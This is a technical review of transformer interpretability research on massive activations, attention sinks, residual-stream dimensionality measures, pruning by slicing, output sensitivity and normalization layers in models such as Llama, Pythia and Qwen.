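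They conclude that a weaker sink is better than a full one or none. But the gain is small, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same kind of masking without retraining slightly lowered all five scores. The choice of coordinates matters much more. On a science-question benchmark, zeroing the coordinates with the largest activations reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 87% to 29%, which agrees with the 2024 finding that models depend on the massive values.

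#### Clamping the massive coordinates

The strongest evidence that the link depends on the model comes from *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Hengyu Li, 2026). In each of three models, Li clamped the three coordinates with the largest massive activations to zero or to their median, applying the clamp between all layers. The table gives the average share of attention on the first token and the model's loss.

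| Model | Attention, intact | Attention, clamped | Loss, intact | Loss, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 4.9% | 3.2 | 14.1 |
| GPT-2 | 54.7% | 55.0% | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64.0% | 71.3% | 3.4 | 9.2 |

In Llama-3-8B, the sink almost vanished, but tokens' attention to themselves and to their immediate predecessors hardly changed. The three coordinates were 788, 1384 and 4062, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues had identified from the weights. The sink disappeared from layer 3 onwards, so massive activations must already matter in layer 3. This fits an origin in layer 2 better than one in layer 6, and Mao and colleagues report a layer 2 origin for a related model.

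GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks even though the clamping badly damaged their predictions. Clamping three random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18 in any model. Massive activations appear one or two layers before the sink in both GPT-2 and Pythia, so this order doesn't show that one causes the other.

Li attributes the difference to architecture. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm and rotary position encoding, which rotates query and key vectors according to their positions. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm. GPT-2 has learned position embeddings, while Pythia uses rotary encoding on only some of the query and key dimensions, where Llama-3-8B uses it on all of them. But the models also differ in size and training data, so comparing three of them can't isolate the cause. The tests used only eight text sequences, and other large coordinates may have preserved the sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia. Clamping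 the coordinates at every token and layer is also a much cruder intervention than changing four values once.

Training experiments support the view that attention sinks don't require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the share of heads in which one token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. This share was 46% in their standard model and 74% in a model that used extra attention instead of feed-forward blocks, even though the second model's largest activation was a sixth as large. Some changes to normalization also suppressed the massive activations but left the sinks in place.

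Massive activations can also grow while attention sinks become less common. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model to predict only tokens with at least about 1,000 tokens of context, its largest activation grew tenfold to 38,470, but the share of heads with a sink fell to 13%. They infer that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are more useful, and that models use massive activations to create sinks when the architecture makes this easy.

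## How much of the apparent collapse comes from a few outlier tokens?

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the apparent collapse comes from the first token of each text. Massive activations make that token's vector so long that it dominates the variance, while the other vectors stay spread over many directions. In Pythia and Qwen models, the collapse remains when the first token is excluded, but the evidence suggests that a few other long vectors cause it.

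### One long vector is enough

For the uncentred activation vectors $x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}$ of one text, the largest squared singular value is the largest sum of squared dot products that any vector *v* of length 1 can have with them:

$$\sigma_1^2 = \max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i (x_i \cdot v)^2$$

Any particular *v* therefore gives a lower bound. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues choose the direction of the first token, $v = x_0/\|x_0\|$. The first token then contributes its full squared length *M*. Every other token contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is its angle to the first token, so

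$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \sum_{i \ne 0} \|x_i\|^2 \cos^2\theta_i = M + \alpha R$$

Here *R* is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. The alignment *α* is the average of their $\cos^2\theta_i$, weighted by squared length, and lies between 0 and 1. The squared singular values sum to *M* + *R*, so the first direction's share is at least (*M* + *αR*)/(*M* + *R*).

The table applies this bound to a text of 1,000 tokens in which every vector except the first has length 1, so *R* is 999. We assume the worst case, *α* = 0, where the bound reduces to the *M*/(*M* + *R*) mentioned earlier. For the last column, we convert the same paper's upper limit on the entropy of the spectrum to an effective rank based on squared singular values.

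| Length of first vector | *M* | Smallest possible share of first direction | Largest possible effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 723 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 90.9% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1.01 |

A first vector ten times as long as the others has little effect, but one 100 times as long is enough to cause a collapse. The other vectors' alignment with the first matters much less. If they were all at 60° to it, *α* would be 0.25, and the share in the third row would rise only from 90.9% to 93.2%.

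The bound holds even if the other 999 vectors are all at right angles to each other, so you can't infer from a share near 100% that the other tokens have lost any dimensions.

### Compression in the middle layers

Trained models reach these ratios in their middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 math problems through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. In each model, the entropy of the spectrum dropped when the first token's vector became much longer, and the layer-to-layer changes in entropy and vector length had an average correlation of −0.9. Each model's jump in length comes at the same layer for every text (layer 5 in Pythia-410M). In Pythia-410M's middle layers, the theoretical limit on the entropy almost equals the measured value, and *αR* is small compared with *M*, so the length of this one vector explains nearly all of the drop.

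The spectrum widens again near the output. From about halfway through the network, the other tokens' vectors grow while the first token's length levels off or falls, and the ratio drops from over 1,000 to below 10. In Gemma 7B, all the vectors start out long, and the ratio instead becomes high because the other tokens' vectors shrink.

The theorem shows that a very long vector must compress the spectrum, but not that the spectrum would be wide without it. The researchers tested this in Llama 3 8B by removing the first feed-forward block's output from the first token only. The token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, instead of becoming at least 100 times as long. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5, whereas it normally falls to 0.02. The attention sink also disappeared. The first token normally receives at least 30% of the attention in 85% to 100% of heads, but after the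 change it did so in none.

The paper describes the entropy both as normalized and as measured in bits, and the two readings imply different widths for the resulting spectrum. If the values are fractions of the maximum, 0.5 corresponds to an effective rank of about 14 for a 200-token text, and 0.02 corresponds to 1.1. If they are in bits, the effective ranks are 1.4 and 1.01. The first reading is more plausible, since an effective rank of 1.4 would still be a collapse.

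Several blocks build up the long vector in Qwen2 7B and Pythia-410M. Removing one block's output reduced the compression, and removing the outputs of all these blocks eliminated it.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the middle layers as a phase in which the model compresses information. They point out that linear classifiers trained on the activations perform best at 25% to 75% of the network's depth, where the entropy is lowest. But this entropy depends almost entirely on the first token, so one has to measure the other tokens' vectors separately to see whether they are compressed too.

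### Leaving out the first token

Delisle and Tan recalculated the principal components of middle-layer activations with and without the first token, using 128 Wikipedia passages cut off at 128 tokens. The table gives PC1's share of the variance after centring.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
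| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 8.8% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual settings, about one token in 77 causes the entire apparent collapse. If PC1's share of the variance is $p_1$, the participation ratio must lie between $1/p_1$ and $1/p_1^2$. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio is at most 1.07 with the first token and at least 35 without it. For comparison, it was about 25 in the earlier layers of Oskin's small 12-layer models.

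Llama's tokenizer normally adds a special marker as the first token of every text. When the marker is omitted, PC1 still explains 91% of the variance after the first token is excluded, so other tokens must be contributing to the dominant direction.

Gemma-2-2B's collapse depends on the marker. PC1's share is only 9% when the marker is absent from the input, and 15% when it is in the input but excluded from the calculation. The 66.7% in the table is probably misleading. With a limit of 512 tokens instead of 128, excluding the first position changed nothing, which suggests that in shorter passages this position held padding and the marker came later.

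### What carries PC1 in Pythia and Qwen?

The remaining collapse most likely comes from long vectors after the first token. First tokens make up about 1.3% of the text in these experiments. Delisle and Tan classify 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2 as having unusually long vectors, which is close to one per passage. They classify 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B, so for these models many passages must contain a long vector after the first token. In Pythia-1.4B, a token's coordinate along PC1 correlates with the length of its vector at over 0.999, even among tokens after the first.

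If each chunk of text has a fixed number of long vectors, longer chunks dilute them with ordinary tokens, so the ratio of PC1's variance to all other variance should fall in inverse proportion to chunk length. If ordinary tokens carried PC1, chunk length would make little difference. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance was 87.6% with chunks of 128 tokens, 66.6% with 512 and 33.0% with 2,049. The corresponding ratios are 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49, so the ratio fell about fourfold each time the chunks became four times as long, as expected if each chunk has a fixed number of long vectors.

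One study could thus report that PC1 holds 88% of the variance in a layer, and another 33% for the same layer, only because they divided the text differently.

Delisle and Tan got the clearest result in a related model, Qwen3-8B-Base, by removing tokens according to the length of their vectors instead of their position. In layer 7, removing the longest 0.8% of vectors, or about one per 128-token chunk, cut PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length gave the same result, so there is a wide gap between these vectors and the rest. By layer 30 the gap had narrowed, and no vector exceeded 20 times the median.

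The same pattern appears across the layers of Pythia-160M. PC1 holds 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 21% after the second layer, 59% after the third and 93% after the fourth. It stays near 90% for several layers, falls to 45% after the eleventh and rises to 64% after the last. The final normalization then reduces it to 6%. Normalization gives all vectors a similar length, so we would expect this drop if differences in length caused PC1's dominance. In untrained copies of the model, PC1 never held more than about 5%.

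No one has published a test that removes the long vectors from Qwen-2.5-7B and recalculates PC1. PC1's 99.7% share of the variance in that model could still have another cause, but Qwen3's behavior makes that unlikely.

### Component counts for ordinary words

The choice of tokens may also explain why *Model Internal Sleuthing* finds two groups of models. In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, the number of principal components needed to capture most of the variance collapses in the middle layers and recovers in the last ones. In BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, it declines gradually.

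The counts use only the vectors of words in sentences, so they exclude start markers. Llama and Gemma add one by default, and it carries their massive activations. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 don't add one, so the first word of a sentence can have a massive activation and enter the sample. The largest value in the middle layers was about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, even though that model has massive activations at its first token. Llama's decline may therefore look gradual only because the sample left out its outliers.

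Words remain easy to tell apart in the collapsed layers. Linear classifiers could still identify a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, with high accuracy, so the small remaining variance contains usable information.

The variance outside PC1 is also widely spread. Delisle and Tan found that the next 64 components capture 46% of it in GPT-2, 41% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 31% in Llama-3.1-8B and 26% in Pythia-6.9B.

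### Nine-tenths of the width

Wang and colleagues report the highest published estimates, around 90% of the width for the residual stream. They discard unusually long vectors and use unsquared singular values. The table gives their effective ranks for the middle layers, with the percentage of the width in brackets, based on 10 million activation vectors from each location.

| Model and text | Width | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
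|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed English | 4,096 | 2,506 (61%) | about 90% | 3,611 (88%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 768 | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| GPT-2, mixed English | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
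| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |

Removing the outliers accounts for only part of the distance between one dimension and 90% of the width. The choice of measure accounts for the rest. We can see this with a simple spectrum in which the variance of the *i*-th component is proportional to $i^{-3/4}$, in a stream of width 4,096:

| Measure | Result | Share of width |
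|---|---|---|
| PC1's share of the variance | 3.5% | – |
| Participation ratio | 316 | 8% |
| Effective rank, squared singular values | 1,633 | 40% |
| Components for 90% of variance | 2,819 | 69% |
| Effective rank, singular values | 3,628 | 89% |

This spectrum comes close to two separate measurements of Llama-3.1-8B without its outliers, the 2.9% for PC1 and the effective rank of 3,611. Real spectra needn't follow such a simple rule, so the other rows are only rough guides. They suggest that even without the outliers, one could describe the same activations as using 8% or 89% of the width.

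The Qwen3 models are exceptions to the 90% figure. Code is a narrower kind of text, which may explain the 49% but not the 39% for Qwen3-4B, which comes from the same English mixture as most of the other results. The exclusion rule may have left some long vectors in the sample, because the longest vectors inflate the standard deviation used to set the cutoff. For example, if one vector in 1,000 has length 10,000 and the rest have length 100, the cutoff is about 1,670, so a vector 15 times the usual length stays in.

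A single leftover direction could produce the low figure on its own. If one direction held 99.2% of the variance in a stream of width 2,560 and the others shared the rest equally, the effective rank would be 990.

### Why attention outputs are narrower

Attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the width in most of these models. Wang and colleagues trace this to the output matrix $W_O$, which maps the combined results of all the heads, *Z*, into the residual stream. The variance of the output along a direction *e* of length 1 is a product of two factors:

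$$\text{Var}(Z W_O e) = \|W_O e\|^2 \; \text{Var}(Z \hat{v}), \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{W_O e}{\|W_O e\|}$$

The first factor is how strongly the matrix transmits that direction, and the second is how much the heads' results vary along the matching direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest output directions are strong mainly because the heads' results vary a lot along the matching directions, while the weakest are weak mainly because the matrix transmits them weakly. The heads' results have a higher effective rank before they pass through the matrix than after.

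Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads' outputs overlap. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads that each write up to 128 dimensions, for a total of at most 4,096, the width of the stream. The heads could fill the stream only if no two of them shared a direction.

The residual stream can span more directions than a single attention block's output, because the feed-forward blocks write along most directions in most of these models and attention blocks in different layers can write along different directions.

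## How many dimensions does the model's output depend on?

Over a wide range of text, a model's output depends on most of the residual stream's dimensions. But a single prediction may depend strongly on only a few directions, which can change from one input to the next. Estimates for Llama 3.1 8B range from about 7 of its 4,096 dimensions to 97% of them, largely because researchers measure different kinds of dependence.

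### Variance and sensitivity

Removing a direction from the stream changes the output only if activations have a sizeable component along it and later blocks respond to that component. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, combine both conditions in one formula. They measure the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a small change *δ* to one token's activation,

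$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where the matrix *H* describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Removing a direction *u* of length 1 from the activation *x* means that $\delta = -(u \cdot x)\,u$. If *H* is about the same for all tokens, the average cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(u^\top C u)\,(u^\top H u)$$

Here *C* is the average of $x x^\top$, the uncentred covariance matrix, so the first factor is the variance along *u*, measured from zero instead of from the mean. The second factor is the sensitivity. The effect of removing a direction with variance 100 and sensitivity 0.001 is 0.05. For a direction with variance 0.1 and sensitivity 10, the effect is 0.5, ten times as large, although the variance is a thousand times smaller.

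To check their estimates of sensitivity, Thrash and colleagues changed activations in Llama 3.2 3B by the same amount in different directions. Changes along directions with higher estimated sensitivity generally affected the predictions more.

Some researchers still use variance in place of sensitivity. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use the covariance of the activations to estimate how many directions have no effect on the output. This assumes that low-variance directions don't affect the output. They also added a vector to the activations to change a trait such as formality, and found that adding a random perpendicular vector as well made little difference. But their main tests measure only five such traits, so the tests could miss changes in what the text is about.

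### Restoring components one by one

Wang and colleagues zeroed the activations in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, then restored principal components in order of variance. Recovering 99% of the lost performance required 96.9% of the residual stream's dimensions, or about 3,970. It required 95.3% of the dimensions for the feed-forward output but only 39.1% for the attention output.

Attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the width, so many of their weaker directions vary but contribute little to the predictions. The percentages understate the difference between attention and the stream, because zeroing the stream deletes everything the model has computed so far, while zeroing one attention output leaves the rest of the stream in place. The remaining 1% of the damage is therefore much smaller for attention, which meets this stricter standard with fewer dimensions.

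The 96.9% may overstate how many dimensions of the stream matter, partly because the components are restored in order of variance. Wang and colleagues also leave out unusually long vectors, so the direction of the massive activations could rank low. If the test text includes first tokens, their massive activations would be missing until that direction is restored. Clamping the massive coordinates badly damaged the predictions of the related Llama-3-8B, so restoring this one direction late could account for much of the delay in recovering the model's output.

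### Slicing the stream

*SliceGPT* (2024) removes low-variance directions from every layer to make a model smaller. It runs sample text through the model, finds the principal components of the activations and rotates the stream so that each coordinate is one component. It then deletes the coordinates with the least variance, together with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. According to *IrekoGPT* (2026), a later method that builds on it, deleting these coordinates minimizes the squared error in the activations. Each layer has its own principal components, so the sliced model needs an extra matrix between layers to convert from one set to the next.

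After losing 25% of their width, OPT 66B, Llama-2 70B and Phi-2 kept 99%, 96% and 87% of their performance on tasks they hadn't been trained for. Thrash and colleagues later compared this method with one that considers both variance and sensitivity. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

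| Width removed | Multiple choice, variance only | Multiple choice, with sensitivity | GSM8K, variance only | GSM8K, with sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| 10% | 65.8% | 66.3% | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| 20% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 74.0% | 75.1% |
| 25% | 58.0% | 59.0% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| 30% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 52.8% | 55.1% |

Multiple-choice scores understate the damage because random guessing would score about 32% on these seven benchmarks. At 25% slicing, the variance-only model keeps 85% of its original score but only 71% of its lead over guessing. On GSM8K, where guessing rarely helps, it keeps 74% of its original score.

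The choice of directions makes a larger difference to the predictions. Removing 30% of the width raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B from 11.8 to 57.2 when the directions were chosen by variance alone, and to 30.1 when they were chosen by variance and sensitivity together.

Removing 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's width changed its predictions by a KL divergence of 0.40, even with the better method. On a geometric average, the sliced model gives tokens sampled from the original about two-thirds of the probability the original gave them. If the output depended on only a few hundred directions in each layer, a good method could remove that much width while barely changing the predictions.

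Slicing alters every layer at once, so small errors can accumulate, and a better choice of directions might do less harm. Retraining can also repair some of the damage, and a retrained Llama-2 70B reached 99% of its original performance with 25% of its width removed. The losses without retraining therefore measure how many dimensions the trained model uses, which may be more than it needs.

### From the first layer to the last

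A different approach follows a tiny change in the stream through the layers. The Jacobian of a layer, $J_\ell$, is the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in the layer's input into the resulting change in its output. By the chain rule, the product of these matrices gives the effect of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B:

$$P = J_{31}\,J_{30} \cdots J_0$$

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated this product and its singular values, which measure how strongly the layers together amplify each direction. The effective rank, computed from the squared singular values, was 6.7, compared with 5.9 in Gemma 4 E4B and about 42 in OLMo 3 7B. It was about 326 in an untrained copy of OLMo, so training produces most of the concentration.

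For the last layer of Llama alone, the figure was about 436, which is probably too low because the calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values. This cutoff matters much less for the full product, where a few singular values dominate.

Multiplying many matrices can turn small differences into large ones. If every layer amplified one direction 20% more than another, after 32 layers the first would have been amplified about 342 times as much as the second. The square of that ratio is about 117,000.

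*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that dimensionality falls steadily through the layers. It freezes each nonlinear step at the value it takes on a given input, which makes the whole model a linear map for that input. It measures dimensionality by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is even less sensitive to weak directions than the effective rank. Fernando and Guitchounts cite values of about 1 to 3 for Llama 3.2 3B.

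### Does this rank limit the number of features?

Fernando and Guitchounts's measurements don't support their conclusion that the low rank limits how many independent features one forward pass can carry from embedding to output.

A low effective rank means that a few directions dominate, but the layers can still transmit the others. Suppose the layers amplify six directions 1,000 times and the other 4,090 three times. The effective rank is about 6.5, although every direction comes out stronger than it went in. Whether later components can read the weaker directions depends on the noise and interference along them, which the effective rank doesn't measure.

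The calculation also differs from a real forward pass in two ways. Fernando and Guitchounts run each block on a single token that can attend only to itself, so the product of the Jacobians leaves out what attention brings in from other tokens. They also average each block's Jacobian over 1,000 passages before multiplying. If a small step along some direction raises an output by 3 in one passage and lowers it by 3 in another, the average derivative is zero, even though the output depends on that direction in both passages.

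The amplifier that produces massive activations may explain part of the concentration, because a token that attends only to itself is in the same situation as the first token in a sequence. The steepest collapse occurs in the early layers, where such amplifiers are found.

Even an exact rank of seven wouldn't limit the model to seven features, because superposition allows more features than dimensions. Later blocks also compute features that weren't in the token's embedding, so a feature can affect the output without being carried from the first layer to the last.

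### Curvature around one prediction

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, measure sensitivity at the output itself. Let *J* be the Jacobian from the activations at one layer to the scores of all possible next tokens, and *p* the model's probabilities for those tokens. The sensitivity matrix for one prediction is

$$K = J^\top F J, \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

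*K* plays the same role as *H*, in that a small change *δ* produces a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top K \delta$. The matrix describes how the KL divergence curves around its minimum, so this is a test of curvature.

In almost every layer of models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, changes along the most sensitive directions altered the prediction by orders of magnitude more than equally large changes perpendicular to them. The participation ratio of *K* rose with depth but stayed far below the width.

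The formula explains why a single prediction has few sensitive directions. If the model is torn between two tokens, with a probability of 1/2 each, the part of *F* that isn't zero is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & -1/4 \\ -1/4 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so *K* has at most one sensitive direction, however wide the model is. With *k* possible tokens, it has at most *k* − 1. If every other token also has a small probability, *K* has more sensitive directions, but they are weak.

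The sensitive direction changes between inputs because different inputs involve different tokens. If we ignore the final normalization, this direction in the last layer is the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two tokens being compared. The output for one sentence might depend on the difference between "Paris" and "Lyon", and the output for another on the difference between "is" and "was". A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has enough such differences to span every dimension of the stream.

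*K* also leaves out effects on later predictions. A direction that does not affect the next-token prediction may hold information that attention retrieves ten tokens later.

Some of the reported ranks may not refer to single inputs, since an appendix describes averaging *K* over a batch. Even an average over many inputs can have a low participation ratio if a few directions are much more sensitive than the rest, so a participation ratio of 50, for example, doesn't mean that the other directions can be deleted safely.

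### Directions around the predicted token

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) divides each activation into four parts. The first is its component along the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict. Guda removes this component, then finds the principal components of the remaining activations across prompts. The leading ones, along which the activations differ most, form the second part. Removing those and repeating the analysis gives the third part, and the fourth contains the thousands of remaining dimensions.

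In ten instruction-tuned models, the participation ratio averaged about 4 for the second part and 10.5 for the third. Neither figure grew with model width, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. Guda interprets the first three parts as a narrow interface for prediction that stays the same size as models get wider.

But the small counts may come from the prompts, which are 14 questions in 16 versions each, made by combining four changes such as a paraphrase or a different format instruction. If each change shifted the activations in the same way for every question, all 224 prompts would fit into 17 dimensions even in a wider model, 13 for the differences between questions and 4 for the changes. On 96 more varied story openings, the average for the second part rose from 4 to 13.6, and Guda agrees that the count depends on how much the prompts require the model to distinguish.

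The participation ratios also measure variance between prompts, not influence on the output. Guda tested influence by disturbing each part in an early layer. Scrambling the thousands of remaining dimensions changed the next-token prediction by an average KL divergence of 2.8, 50 to 1,000 times the effect of disturbing the second or third part. Each dimension in the small parts had more effect on average, but the remaining dimensions had a far larger effect in total.

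Some of that damage may come from scrambling constants that the model relies on, because the remainder includes most of the average activation.

Models can also do without some high-variance directions surprisingly easily. When Guda rotated the second part by about 100 degrees, later layers brought it back to within 2 degrees of its original direction in all seven models without a mixture-of-experts design. Other directions or other tokens must therefore have held enough information to restore it.

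### One input and many inputs

The low and high counts are compatible if different inputs use different directions. Suppose a model handles 500 equally common kinds of input, each of which depends equally on seven directions, and all 3,500 directions are perpendicular. A measurement on any one input gives an effective rank of 7. To measure them together, we average the squared sensitivities:

$$\Sigma = \text{average over inputs of } J^\top J$$

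This pooled matrix has an effective rank of 3,500. Slicing removes the same directions for every input, so removing any one of these 3,500 would damage this model, even though most inputs don't depend on that direction.

In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) estimate that the pooled matrix for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has an effective rank of about 1,990, or 86% of the model's width of 2,304. Computing the matrix would have taken too long, so they used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to about a million features, the number of features with a clear effect on the output rose from 328 to 1,427. They fitted a curve to the counts for the four largest dictionaries and used the level where the curve flattens out as their estimate of the effective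 rank.

This is weak evidence for the exact figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from 545 to 5,130, more than twice the width, and the number of features can differ from the number of independent directions. A participation ratio computed from the features' effects was only about 280. The slicing experiments are better evidence that the output depends on much of the width, because they remove dimensions and measure the damage directly.

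## Do normalization layers help or hurt?

Normalization hides nearly all of an outlier token's content from the blocks that read it, but little of an ordinary token's. It also makes large models easier to train. The size of massive activations depends heavily on where normalization is applied. When a model also normalizes each block's output before adding it to the stream, its largest activations shrink and its predictions don't get worse.

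### What each formula discards

Subtracting the mean of a vector's coordinates, as LayerNorm does, removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the remainder a length of $\sqrt{d}$, whatever its length was before. Brody, Alon and Yahav described the two steps this way in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023). If $\hat{1}$ is the all-ones vector scaled to length 1, then before the gain and shift,

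$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x_\perp}{\|x_\perp\|}, \quad x_\perp = x - (x \cdot \hat{1})\,\hat{1}, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

For example, LayerNorm turns (4, 2, 1, 1) into (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82). It gives the same output for (8, 4, 2, 2), which is twice as long, and for (14, 12, 11, 11), which has 10 added to every coordinate. RMSNorm also gives the same output for the first two vectors, but a different output for the third.

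Normalization removes little information. In a stream of width 4,096, LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes one direction, the all-ones direction, and both LayerNorm and RMSNorm remove the vector's length, which is one number per token. RMSNorm's outputs lie on a sphere that spans all 4,096 dimensions, so later blocks can still read features along every direction. If one feature doubles while the others stay the same, the vector's direction changes and a later block can detect it. A change disappears only if all the features scale by the same factor.

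Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, point out that the gain and shift can't restore the mean and length that LayerNorm removes from each vector, because they are the same for every token. In a pre-norm model, though, the residual stream keeps its length, which affects how much a block's output can change its direction: the same output turns a short vector more than a long one.

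Gupta and colleagues also checked whether models store anything along the all-ones direction. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and measured the angle between each activation vector and this direction. The average angle was within 1.3° of 90° in six models and 101° in the seventh, GPT-2 XL, which corresponds to about 4% of the squared length lying along the all-ones direction. They conclude that subtracting the mean is redundant.

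The result is not very surprising, since a random vector in 4,096 dimensions is usually within a degree or two of perpendicular to any given direction. LayerNorm also removes the all-ones component before each block, so training puts little pressure on its size. The two Llama models are better evidence because they use RMSNorm, which keeps this component. They could have stored information along this direction, but their average angles were 89.5° and 90.0°.

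### A coordinate of 3,000 and a coordinate of 50

An outlier of 3,000 does far more harm to the rest of a vector than an outlier of 50. Suppose a vector of width 4,096 has one outlier, and its other 4,095 coordinates all have size 1. If the outlier is 3,000, RMSNorm without the gain divides everything by

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{3000^2 + 4095}{4096}} = 46.9$$

The table compares this with an outlier of 50. The last row uses two tokens with the same outlier and random signs on their other coordinates, so that their contents are unrelated.

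| | Outlier of 3,000 | Outlier of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| RMS | 46.9 | 1.27 |
| Outlier after normalization | 63.99 | 39.4 |
| Size of each other coordinate | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Share of squared length outside the outlier | 0.05% | 62% |
| Cosine similarity of two such tokens | 0.9995 | 0.38 |

The first column resembles a token with massive activations. Normalization limits every coordinate, including the outlier, to at most $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 here. But the rest of the vector shrinks 47-fold, and the two unrelated tokens become nearly identical. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 between such tokens once the massive activations had formed.

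Weights 47 times as large would restore the content of such a token, but they would also enlarge every ordinary token's values 47-fold.

Normalization therefore hurts outlier tokens, but the damage is limited. The stream still holds their content, and once a late block cancels the massive values, normalization no longer shrinks the other values. Also, few tokens are affected, and many of them carry little content.

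The second column resembles an ordinary token with an outlier dimension. Its other coordinates keep 79% of their size. If the outlier is about the same on every token, training can compensate fully by making the next weights 27% larger.

### What the learned gain changes

The gain multiplies each coordinate after the division, so it can damp or amplify an outlier. Qiu and colleagues measured gains as low as 0.004 for outlier dimensions.

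With a gain of 0.004, the outlier of 50 in the table enters the next block as 0.16, while the other coordinates stay at 0.79, so the block's input is mostly content. The outlier of 3,000 enters as 0.26, but the other coordinates are still only 0.02. The small gain removes most of the outlier's contribution, but it doesn't restore the other coordinates, which the division has already shrunk.

Qiu and colleagues express this as a bound. Let $r^2$ be the outlier's share of the squared length before normalization, and let its gain be at most *ε* times the largest gain, $\gamma_{\max}$. Then

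$$\text{RMS of the output} \le \gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1 - r^2) + \epsilon^2 r^2}$$

If *ε* is tiny, the bound falls towards zero as the outlier increasingly dominates the vector's norm. For an ordinary token with an outlier of 50, $r^2$ is 0.38 and the bound is 0.79 times the largest gain.

The gain can also make some tokens' vectors longer than others. Without it, every normalized vector has length $\sqrt{d}$. With it, the squared length is

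$$\|\gamma \odot \text{RMSNorm}(x)\|^2 = d \sum_i \gamma_i^2\, \frac{x_i^2}{\|x\|^2}$$

where RMSNorm(*x*) is the vector before the gain. A vector therefore comes out longer if more of its squared length lies in coordinates with large gains. This explains why the gain enlarges the first token's vector just before the massive activations form. In Qwen3-4B, Shi, Wang and colleagues found that the coordinates with the largest gains held more of that vector's squared length than they did for other tokens.

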